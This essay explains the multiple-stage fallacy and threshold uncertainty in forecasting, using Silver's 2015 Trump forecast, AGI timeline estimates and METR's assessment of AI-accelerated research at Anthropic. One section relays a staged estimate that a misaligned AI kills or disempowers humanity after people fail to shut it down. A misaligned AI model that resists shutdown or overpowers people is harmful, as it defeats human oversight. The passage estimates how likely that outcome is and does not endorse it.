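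## Checking for unnecessary conditions and for dependence

A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of her conditions correctly and still get a final probability that is far too low, because some of the conditions are unnecessary or because meeting one makes the others much more likely. The best-known example is from August 2015, when Nate Silver, editor-in-chief of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump won it, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast to explain what he called the multiple-stage fallacy.

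### Silver's six stages of doom

According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article that draws on Yudkowsky's account, Silver thought Trump would have to get through six stages: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%.

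By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Arbital concedes that a low figure may have been reasonable in August, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver's clearer mistake was to give Trump only a 50% chance at each of the last two stages even if he had already passed the first four.

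Some of the link between the stages came from the party's rules. *Did data journalism lose*, a post on a Princeton election blog, argues that by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the nomination rules to favour him. Surviving the early stages therefore made the later ones easier, and it also showed that he was a stronger candidate than he had seemed.

The sixth stage turned out to be unnecessary because Trump won so many delegates in the fifth that there was no fight at the convention. Removing the sixth stage only doubles Silver's total, to about 3%, so most of the error must have come from the other figures.

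Silver explained the mistake differently in May 2016. In a passage quoted in Old Hickory's Weblog's *Nate Silver and predicting Trump* (2016), he wrote that his site's early estimates of Trump's chances, unlike almost all its other forecasts, were "subjective odds" and didn't come from a statistical model. He thought 2% or 5% had been too low, but 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate", according to the excerpt in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016). Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed that the lack of a model was a problem and added that the data had long pointed towards Trump. Morris (2016), writing in Fortune, recalled that Silver's team had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two flimsy candidates from an earlier race.

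Silver's explanation is compatible with Yudkowsky's. A statistical model would probably have used the same polls to estimate Trump's chances at several stages, so good polls would have raised all those chances together. Six separate guesses are not linked in this way unless the forecaster links them.

### What makes the product too low

Yudkowsky's account of the fallacy has three parts, one of which is failing to condition on the earlier stages. Silver knew the chain rule, but Arbital suggests that he was picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to win delegates the following spring. Even forecasters who try to condition usually change their minds too little. Watching an unlikely candidate win four times shocks people into questioning what they believed about him, but imagining the same wins rarely does.

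People also avoid probabilities near 100%. The market's 75% for Trump roughly matched an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention once he had them. Arbital points out that 90% would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read studies of overconfidence. The effect of this caution compounds over a long list. Someone who never goes above 95% can't give a milestone with ten conditions more than 60%, or one with twenty conditions more than 36%. A motivated sceptic can lower the estimate further just by listing more conditions.

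The remaining part is a failure to consider other routes to the same result, which makes the product at best a lower bound.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method at all. "It's a doomed methodology", he wrote, since even Silver couldn't get away with it.

### Five conditions with one hidden cause

A hypothetical example shows how large the conditioning error can be. Suppose a milestone requires five conditions, and all five depend on whether today's approach to AI can be scaled up to human-level ability. Each condition has a 90% chance if it can and a 10% chance if it can't, and the two cases are equally likely. Apart from this shared cause, the conditions are independent.

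Judged on its own, each condition has a probability of 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 50%. A forecaster who multiplies these five figures gets 0.50⁵, or about 3%. The right calculation finds the joint probability in each kind of world and then averages the two:

P(all five) = 0.5 × 0.90⁵ + 0.5 × 0.10⁵ = 0.295

The true figure is therefore about 30%, nearly ten times the naive one. The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster uses the correct conditional probabilities:

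| Conditions already met | Chance that the approach scales | Chance of the next condition | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 41% |
| 2 | 99% | 89% | 37% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90% | 33% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 90% | 30% |

The first condition is nine times as likely to be met if the approach scales as if it doesn't, so meeting it raises the chance that the approach scales from 50% to 90%. The chance of meeting the second condition is then 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82%. Once both are met, the approach almost certainly scales, so the chance of meeting each later condition, given the earlier ones, stays close to 90%.

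A forecaster who knows all this can still adjust far too little for dependence. If she raises the last four figures from 50% to 70%, she may feel that she has allowed for it generously, but her overall probability is only 12%.

The same approach can reproduce Trump's case. Suppose there was a 20% chance that his support was solid, giving him a 90% chance at every stage, and an 80% chance that it was a fad, giving him 40%. His average chance at each stage, judged from August 2015, would have been 50%, just as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six would have been 11%, and after he passed four, his chance of passing the other two would have been 72%. These are close to the figure Silver later preferred and to the market price. The example shows that 50% for each stage, judged separately, was compatible with a total several times higher than 2%. It can't show what Silver should have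 said, because other invented numbers would fit the 50% equally well and give different totals.

Dependence can also lower the combined probability. If a cause is equally likely to be present or absent, and its presence makes one condition 90% likely and another 10% likely while its absence reverses those figures, each condition has a 50% chance on its own. The chance of both is only 9%, compared with the 25% given by multiplying them. Fast AI progress might have this effect on a timeline forecast that requires both investment in chips and the absence of strict regulation, by making the first more likely and the second less likely.

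Reversing the order of two conditions can reveal inconsistent estimates. Suppose a forecaster gives better algorithms a 60% chance, and enough chips a 50% chance if the algorithms exist, which makes the chance of both 30%. She then considers chips first and gives them a 40% chance. To be consistent, she must give the algorithms a 75% chance if there are enough chips. If she estimates 60% instead, the chance of both comes out at 24%, so at least one of her four estimates is wrong.

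### Conditioning in name only

A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has conditioned enough. In a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog used five stages to estimate the chance that a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers didn't intend) will kill or disempower everyone. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training leaves them badly misaligned, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss, and 80% that it can then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%.

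Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had conditioned each probability on the earlier steps. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying so doesn't guarantee that a forecaster has avoided the fallacy. He objected particularly to taking an "outside view" of each step, which here means choosing a moderate probability because the subject is uncertain. Once a forecaster imagines a specific world in which several surprising things have already happened, she has to ask what that world is like.

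For example, if ordinary training has failed to align an AI, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog had expected, and better methods are more likely to fail too. If this raised his last three figures from 30%, 40% and 80% to 50%, 60% and 90%, his total would be 7.3%, almost three times as high. The higher figures are invented, and he might already have allowed for the link, since the 30% alone doesn't show what he had in mind when he chose it.

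Harms also named routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out, including people using an obedient AI to commit an atrocity. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated the probability of misuse separately at 8%, about three times the 2.6% he got by multiplying the five stages. Quoting only the 2.6% as the chance of catastrophe from AI would leave out most of his estimate.

### The forum's objections to the 2043 estimate

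Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's forecast in their paper and say they avoided his mistake. They say their conditions cover many routes because none requires a particular kind of algorithm. Many people who commented on the estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed, and they questioned several conditions, including the ones about learning speed and robots.

The estimate gives a 40% chance that AGI will learn faster than humans. Critics replied that AI already does. One pointed out that the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing to superhuman play in three days. Another noted that an AI needs to learn a skill only once, because its developers can copy the result to every other machine, whereas each medical student has to start from scratch. Sanders answered that programs learn games quickly because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and score it without effort.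 Self-driving cars have neither advantage and have taken longer to learn to drive than teenagers do. He doubted that an AI could become an excellent swimming teacher by practising on thousands of children at once.

Sanders conceded, however, that slow learning would not be an obstacle if AGI already existed. It becomes one only if AGI arrives late, because an AGI invented in 2038 would have just a few years to learn nearly every job. Fast learning is therefore necessary in some futures and optional in others. A forecaster can allow for this without deleting the condition. If s is the share of futures that don't need it, and p is its probability in the rest, she should replace p with:

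s + (1 − s) × p

Suppose that in half of the futures with the right algorithms, the algorithms arrived early enough that fast learning wasn't necessary. The 40% would become 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 70%, and the final estimate would rise from 0.4% to 0.7%. Half is generous, because the authors expected AGI to arrive near the end of the period if it arrived in time.

The objection to requiring robots was that an AI could hire people to do its physical work. Sanders agreed that AI could have great influence that way, but he thought it would be silly to call all human work automated if everyone still had to go to work. He is right about the paper's milestone, which includes physical jobs. A reader who cares only about AI's power over the economy has a different milestone in mind and can drop the robot condition.

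Dropping both conditions raises the total from 0.4% to 1.7%:

0.0040 ÷ (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.017

The result is approximate because the figures later in the list were estimated assuming that both conditions had been met. Without robots, for example, AI could do less of the world's work, so companies might need fewer chips but would also have less reason to build chip factories.

Another commenter thought the authors had chosen the wrong milestone. The contest's organisers had written that their real interest was in the threat AI might pose to humanity's survival, and a superhuman AI could be dangerous while still too expensive to replace a cleaner. A milestone based on dangerous AI would not require cheap running costs or robots, and removing those two conditions gives a probability of about 4%. If a massive expansion of chips and electricity is also unnecessary, the probability is 9%. Redefining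 the milestone therefore makes far more difference than removing learning speed and robots from the original list.

Other readers accepted the conditions but doubted the conditional probabilities. The estimated 30% chance of derailment by war depends heavily on Taiwan's chip factories. One commenter argued that Taiwan would matter much less by that point on the list, because the earlier conditions already assume a massive expansion of chip production. Sanders called this a great criticism and said that he and Allyn-Feuer might have relied too much on where factories are today. However, halving the risk of derailment by war would raise the final estimate only to 0.49%.

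The same commenter objected more broadly that better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computing and better robots all look like parts of one trend. To test this, the paper suggests that readers who think some conditions nearly always occur together keep the least likely one and set the others to 100%. If all five technical conditions are one development, only the 16% for running cost remains, and the total becomes 0.16 × 0.38, or 6%. Dependence among the technical conditions can't raise the estimate further unless the 16% is too low. The 6% is 15 times the published figure and would have changed the paper's title, but it is still below the 10% at the bottom of the contest judges' range.

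The paper shows some signs of the other source of low totals, a reluctance to give high probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that they find it hard to go above 80% for avoiding derailment by war, or to approach 100% for pandemics. None of their ten figures is above 95%. But halving the probability they gave to each of the five disruptions would raise the total to only 0.67%, so caution about disruptions can't explain much of the gap between their estimate and the judges'.

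### The same list with a deadline of 2100

The authors' main defence of their list is the 41% it gives for 2100, which comes from these figures:

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| Fast learning | 40% | Not needed |
| Running cost | 16% | 75% |
| Robots | 60% | 90% |
| Chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI | 90% | 95% |
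| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 98% |
| Total | 0.4% | 41% |

Most of the changes are easy to justify. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare doubting that factories could expand enough in nearly 80 years to arguing in 1880 that companies would never make enough cars for every home. Most wars and depressions would also leave time to recover. The authors dropped fast learning as a condition because an AGI invented in 2060 or 2070 could learn nearly every job by the end of the century even at a human pace.

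The 41% total for 2100 shows that a long list of conditions needn't give a tiny probability. That total is about 100 times the one for 2043, and changes to running cost and fast learning alone account for a factor of nearly 12, so much of the authors' pessimism about 2043 comes from those two conditions.

The 2100 version is a weak test for dependence, however, because a mistake that could greatly distort the 2043 total might hardly change the 2100 total. The chance of meeting all the conditions can't exceed the chance of meeting the least likely one. For 2100, that chance is 75%, less than twice the total, so ignoring dependence completely could have made the total too low by a factor of less than two. For 2043, it is 16%, so the same mistake could have made the total too low by a factor of up to 40.

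### In defence of multiplying

The strongest reply to Yudkowsky is that the arithmetic is valid. If the conditional probabilities are right, the chain rule can't give too low a total, so the fallacy lies in the figures or in the choice of conditions. Even the critique of Silver uses the rule, splitting the market's 75% into an 80% chance and a 90% chance. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people also make the opposite mistake of accepting a detailed argument without multiplying the chances that each of its steps is right.

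Yudkowsky's other main target was the blogger jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) replied that he had conditioned every figure on the earlier steps succeeding. For instance, he thought a simulation of his brain was fairly unlikely to be too expensive to run, because a society able to scan the brain would probably have very cheap computers. He had also considered physical revival, but gave it less than a 0.1% chance. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had chosen the probability at which he would sign up before making the estimate. He admitted that an early version had so many entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

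jefftk agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprising events and fully absorb what they would mean, and he saw this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he thought Yudkowsky needed more than two examples to condemn the method. Nobody yet knows whether cryonics works, so only Silver's forecast has been shown to be badly wrong, and a single event can't show that a method fails in general.

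The complaint about missing routes is also weaker than it sounds when the milestone implies the conditions. If meeting every condition guarantees the milestone, then:

P(milestone) = P(all conditions) ÷ P(all conditions, given the milestone)

Suppose that all ten conditions are met in 80% of the futures where transformative AGI arrives by 2043. The true probability is then 0.4% ÷ 0.80, or 0.5%. For routes that skip a condition to raise it to 10% on their own, all ten conditions would have to be met in only 4% of those futures.

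It is hard to see how the share could be that low. Transformative AGI, as the paper defines it, requires cheap computing and capable robots, and it can't arrive on time if a war delays it past the deadline. Only fast learning and a massive expansion of chips and electricity are clearly optional. One commenter wanted to add an international race to build AGI, but a race would still have to produce algorithms and chips. It would make the listed conditions more likely, and Sanders said the paper's figures didn't explicitly allow for that. Missing routes are therefore a less serious concern about the 2043 estimate than the possibility that its probabilities are too low.

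Listing alternative routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability, just as listing requirements can shrink it. To mock the outside view, Harms imagined someone who splits the next century into years, gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each, and concludes that AI has a 63% chance of killing everyone. Each year's 1% risk sounds modest, and hardly anyone would bother to argue that the right figure for 2093 is 0.1%. Similarly, a forecaster who thought of ten events that might speed up AI, and gave each an independent 5% chance of bringing AGI by 2043, would reach 40% before considering any other evidence.

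Shared causes make this error worse. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. But suppose all five are impossible in 80% of futures and each has a 50% chance in the other 20%. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 19%.

Counting the ways an outcome could happen is also an unreliable way to estimate its probability. In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 20 ways the world might miss transformative AGI by 2043 and two ways it might get there, which would give a starting guess of 9%. They admit that a list of 20 successes and two failures would have given 91%. They still conclude that there are many more ways to fail than to succeed, but the number of ways depends on how finely someone divides them.

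### A checklist

A forecaster can run through these checks before quoting a total:

1. Imagine that the milestone has happened on time. If a condition could still be unmet, reword it, remove it, or raise its probability to allow for the futures that don't need it.
2. After removing a condition, estimate the ones below it again.
3. For each condition after the first, write down one probability judged from today and another that assumes everything above it. If the two are the same, explain why.
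4. Look for a single unknown that affects several conditions. Work out the total for each way it could turn out, then take the weighted average.
5. Estimate a few conditions in a different order and see whether the total changes.
6. Compare the total with the least likely condition. The further apart they are, the more a mistake about dependence could matter.
7. Use 98% or 99% where the evidence supports it, and don't round down to seem modest.
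8. Before adding another route or a reason for faster progress, check that the existing figures don't already include it.
9. Decide in advance what total would change the decision, and finish the list before multiplying.

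## Handling conditions whose thresholds are poorly known

Some conditions are hard to judge because nobody knows how much of something is enough. An AI company has an Automated Coder (AC) if it would choose its AI over its human programmers. The AI would have to handle long coding projects first, but it's unclear whether those are projects that take a person a month, a year or ten years. A forecaster who doesn't know has to guess how far AI still has to go, as well as how fast it is improving.

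The AI Futures Project has had to make this guess more than once. Its December 2025 model links AC to the time horizon in four steps:

1. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an AC would need, at an 80% success rate on METR's coding tasks.
2. She estimates how fast the horizon is doubling now, and whether later doublings will come more quickly.
3. From these, the model works out how much effective compute an AC would take. Effective compute is the computing power that goes into training, scaled up to allow for better software.
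4. The model simulates the growth of chips, research staff and help from AI, and records when the leading company has that much effective compute.

The third step lets the model allow for chip shortages and faster research, which a simple extrapolation of the horizon leaves out.

### How far a wrong threshold moves the date

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, with a doubling time of T, then changing the required horizon moves the date by:

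T × log₂(new requirement ÷ old requirement)

In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his median for the required horizon from three years to one, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). With a four-month doubling time, this change brings AC forward by 4 × log₂ 3, or about six months. Across the whole range of required horizons, from one month to ten years, the AC date varies by 4 × log₂ 120, or about 28 months. The dates below are calculated from the three-hour horizon that the best models had in September 2026, with a year's work taken as about 2,000 hours.

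| Required horizon | Doublings still needed | Date, doubling every 4 months | Date, doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.8 | August 2028 | May 2029 |
| 1 year | 9.4 | October 2029 | January 2031 |
| 3 years | 11.0 | May 2030 | September 2031 |
| 10 years | 12.7 | December 2030 | July 2032 |

Tripling the requirement delays AC by less than a modest increase in the doubling time does. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 months to 5.5 delays AC by 14 months in the one-year row. Kokotajlo shortened it from 5.5 months to 4 in the same April update.

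The starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 15 months at four months per doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that its test suite has few very long tasks and that METR often has to guess how long people would need for them.

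The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Compared with METR's tasks, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon about 20 times higher on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times lower on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI is about 17 months ahead of METR's trend on the easily checked tasks and four to six months behind it on the randomly chosen ones.

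Redwood's author doesn't think the shortfall on company tasks is growing quickly, while Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work grows every month. This disagreement matters a great deal if the threshold is distant. A constant gap delays AC by a few months wherever the threshold is. But if the horizon on real work doubled only every eight months, a threshold nine doublings away would take six years to reach instead of three.

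In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues went further and doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AC. They could be right, because METR's tasks are defined clearly enough for a computer to score, while a programmer also has to work out what a customer meant or notice that a project no longer makes sense. A company would still need its programmers if AI couldn't do those things, even if it could complete clearly defined tasks of any length. The condition is that AI can do a programmer's job, and the horizon is only evidence about whether it can.

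### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The model behind *AI 2027* had a worse version of the same problem. It forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to AC but somewhat harder. Lifland set the required horizon at ten years, and one of his co-authors set it at a month and a half. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued that both the model's structure and its numbers were flawed, and that the model had hardly been tested against data.

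Much of the critique concerns the "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. The forecasters gave this curve about a 40% chance of being right, and a plain exponential about the same. titotal objected that many different curves are superexponential. Two such curves, each with three adjustable parameters, could both fit METR's data closely, yet one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months.

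An infinite horizon by a fixed date sounds absurd, but it follows from simple assumptions. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Then even an endless series of doublings takes only 40 months:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ 0.10 = 40

On this curve, AI passes every possible threshold within 40 months. Raising the requirement from one month to ten years delays AC by 11 months instead of 28. The unknown threshold matters less here only because the forecaster has made a strong assumption about the shape of the curve, and she may have no better evidence for that assumption than for the threshold.

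titotal also complained that the model fixed the current horizon at exactly 15 minutes, although METR's own graph had wide error bars, and that it used the recent doubling time when the recent speed-up might have been a blip.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He agreed with parts of it and promised several changes to the write-up, but he disagreed about method. In a later forum discussion, a reader suggested that the forecast was really about a weaker coder that could do only tidy tasks. The reply was that such a coder wouldn't count as superhuman. The forecast already allowed for the gap between tidy and messy work, though perhaps not enough.

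Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he set his personal median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked closer to the truth. By then he and his colleagues also listed disagreement about the superexponential curve among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons.

### Replacing one unknown threshold with three

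The table shows how the group's AC medians changed. Lifland's first figure is slightly earlier than the mid-2032 he gave in December. Halstead joined in August with a median of January 2029.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster doublings; for Kokotajlo, also a lower required horizon |
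| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added to the model |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In April the group switched to a new version of METR's time horizon data, added three recently released models, and shortened its estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His experience with the model is separate evidence from its score, which also went into the trend. The score measures how long a task the AI can do, while experience of using it shows how useful an AI with that horizon is. The lower threshold wasn't the main reason for the new dates, since Lifland's median moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's and the update mentions no change to Lifland's requirement.

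In August the group added two other ways to estimate when AC would arrive, which it calls anchors. The one it trusts most is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

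5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 21 months

That gives May 2028. The full model, which also includes AI's help with AI research, led him to the earlier date in the table.

People disagree less about this threshold than about the required horizon. The full model's median for the uplift at AC is 32, and using that instead of 20 would add less than four months. But nobody knows the current uplift. Kokotajlo's lower limit was 1.04, from a METR study that probably understated the benefit because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. With Kokotajlo's other figures unchanged, an uplift of 4 in August would put AC in September 2027, and 1.04 would put it in spring 2030. The new anchor has therefore moved most of the uncertainty from the threshold to the current uplift, which is still an improvement because researchers can measure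 the current uplift.

So far, most of the measurements have come from asking people, and people are poor judges of their own speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results of a randomized METR trial from early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. The tools have improved enormously since then, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed. In May, METR (2026) judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff offered little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were crude.

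Kokotajlo replied that if people always exaggerate uplift by about the same amount, their answers can still show how quickly it is growing. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed grew from 0.25 to 3, which is more than three doublings. He settled on five months per doubling, after allowing for an unusually strong model at the end of that period and for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

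The remaining anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. A forecaster guesses what a company's annual revenue would be when it first had an AC, then finds the matching ECI score. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so guesses that differ tenfold would lead to forecasts about a year apart. Companies report revenue reliably, but it depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power they reserve for customers, as well as on capability.

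Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three anchors, which made him somewhat more confident. But the dates are not three independent confirmations, because the same person chose the parameters for all of them, in the same month and after reading the same news. The group said it had tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the result of the simple uplift calculation before he set his figures for it.

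### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR's estimate overturned these forecasts. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

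Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. A rough calculation gives almost the same figure. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives 1.72. A 1.7-fold speedup in progress is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips.

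Hardly anyone in the group had expected this. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was unsurprised, and pointed out that Anthropic had given a figure of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

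To see what the new figure implied, the group kept only the simulated runs from its model in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date at which these runs reached a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027. In a typical run, AI already matched the median human researcher at choosing research directions by September 2026, and further automation then brought it to SAR. When the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May, the dates became later, because the runs that met both conditions were accelerating less sharply.

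The group set simpler calculations beside it:

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, filtered for a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgment, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up of software research for each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
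| Self-reported speed-up of staff, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Filtering is a sound way to learn from evidence if the model is right and the evidence is certain, but both are doubtful here. Of every 1,000 runs from Kokotajlo's distribution, fewer than 40 would have had a speed-up of 1.7 or more, so the February date comes from runs that the group had considered very unlikely. If the model is missing something, the filter selects whichever parameter values happen to make up for it, and those may give bad forecasts for 2027. The group looked into why its model had been wrong, but described that analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

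The quality of the evidence matters just as much. Suppose a forecaster believed the August model and gave a speed-up of 1.7 or more a 4% chance. She thinks METR would report a doubling in 60% of the cases where the speed-up is real and in 10% of the cases where it isn't. After reading the report, she should put the chance at:

(0.04 × 0.60) ÷ (0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.10) = 20%

If she thought METR would make such a mistake only 1% of the time, the answer would be 71%. All these inputs are invented, but they show why someone who trusted the old model could read the same report and change her mind much less than the group did.

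### How sure METR was

METR described its estimate as very uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The 1.9 from Anthropic's index has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That interval covers only statistical noise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

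The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump doesn't speed up what comes after it, so this reading implies less acceleration. Applying METR's 80% to each figure gives a wide range:

| Reading of the evidence | Overall pace | Pace due to AI alone |
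|---|---|---|
| Low end of METR's range | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| One-off jump and a steeper trend | 1.63 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| High end of METR's range | 3 | 2.6 |

The lowest two rows are within or close to what Greenblatt had expected. Holding the 80% fixed also makes the range look narrower than it is, because the 80% is a guess. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it had lasted. But outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR wrote that much of the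 redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own team disagreed about some of it.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But automating more of the research could speed things up further. METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment. Staff using the latest internal model said they worked about 12 times as fast with it, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

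Some readers wanted more evidence before they changed their forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, from METR itself, who called for far more and far better evidence.

Anthropic's own threshold is a clear number, unlike the horizon an AC needs, but nobody can say with confidence whether the company has reached it. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Cotra thought Anthropic had reached it. If the threshold refers to AI's contribution alone, the 1.7 estimate falls short of it, and METR's range extends well above and below it.

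A forecaster who is unsure about the 1.7 can make one forecast assuming it is about right and another assuming it isn't, then take a weighted average. If she gives the figure a 50% chance of being about right, and gives SAR by the end of 2027 an 80% chance if it is and a 15% chance if it isn't, her overall probability is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.15, or about 48%, which is close to Mowshowitz's estimate.

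### Using a range instead of a single figure

The same averaging works for an unknown threshold. A forecaster who is unsure what horizon an AC needs might give a 20% chance to one month, 30% to one year, 20% to three years, 10% to ten years, and 20% to no horizon being enough. With a four-month doubling time and the dates in the first table, her chance of an AC is 20% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2029 and 80% by the end of 2030. It then stays at 80%, because the remaining 20% is the chance that no horizon is enough. With a single threshold of one year, her chance would have been 0% before October 2029 and 100% afterwards. If she thought a doubling time of 5.5 months was equally likely, her chance for the end of 2029 would fall to 35%, the average of 50% for the four-month doubling time and 20% for the slower one.

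Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed how much this can matter in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), a paper about why humans have found no sign of other civilizations. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying quantities such as the rate at which stars form and the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. People usually use one best guess for each quantity, get a large number, and wonder why we haven't detected any.

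The paper uses an invented example with nine such factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilization. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the expected number is 100, and the chance of finding none is practically zero. But when a computer repeatedly draws all nine factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty in about 21% of draws. The average is still 100 because a few draws produce enormous numbers of civilizations, which offset the many draws where several factors are small at once and the galaxy is empty.

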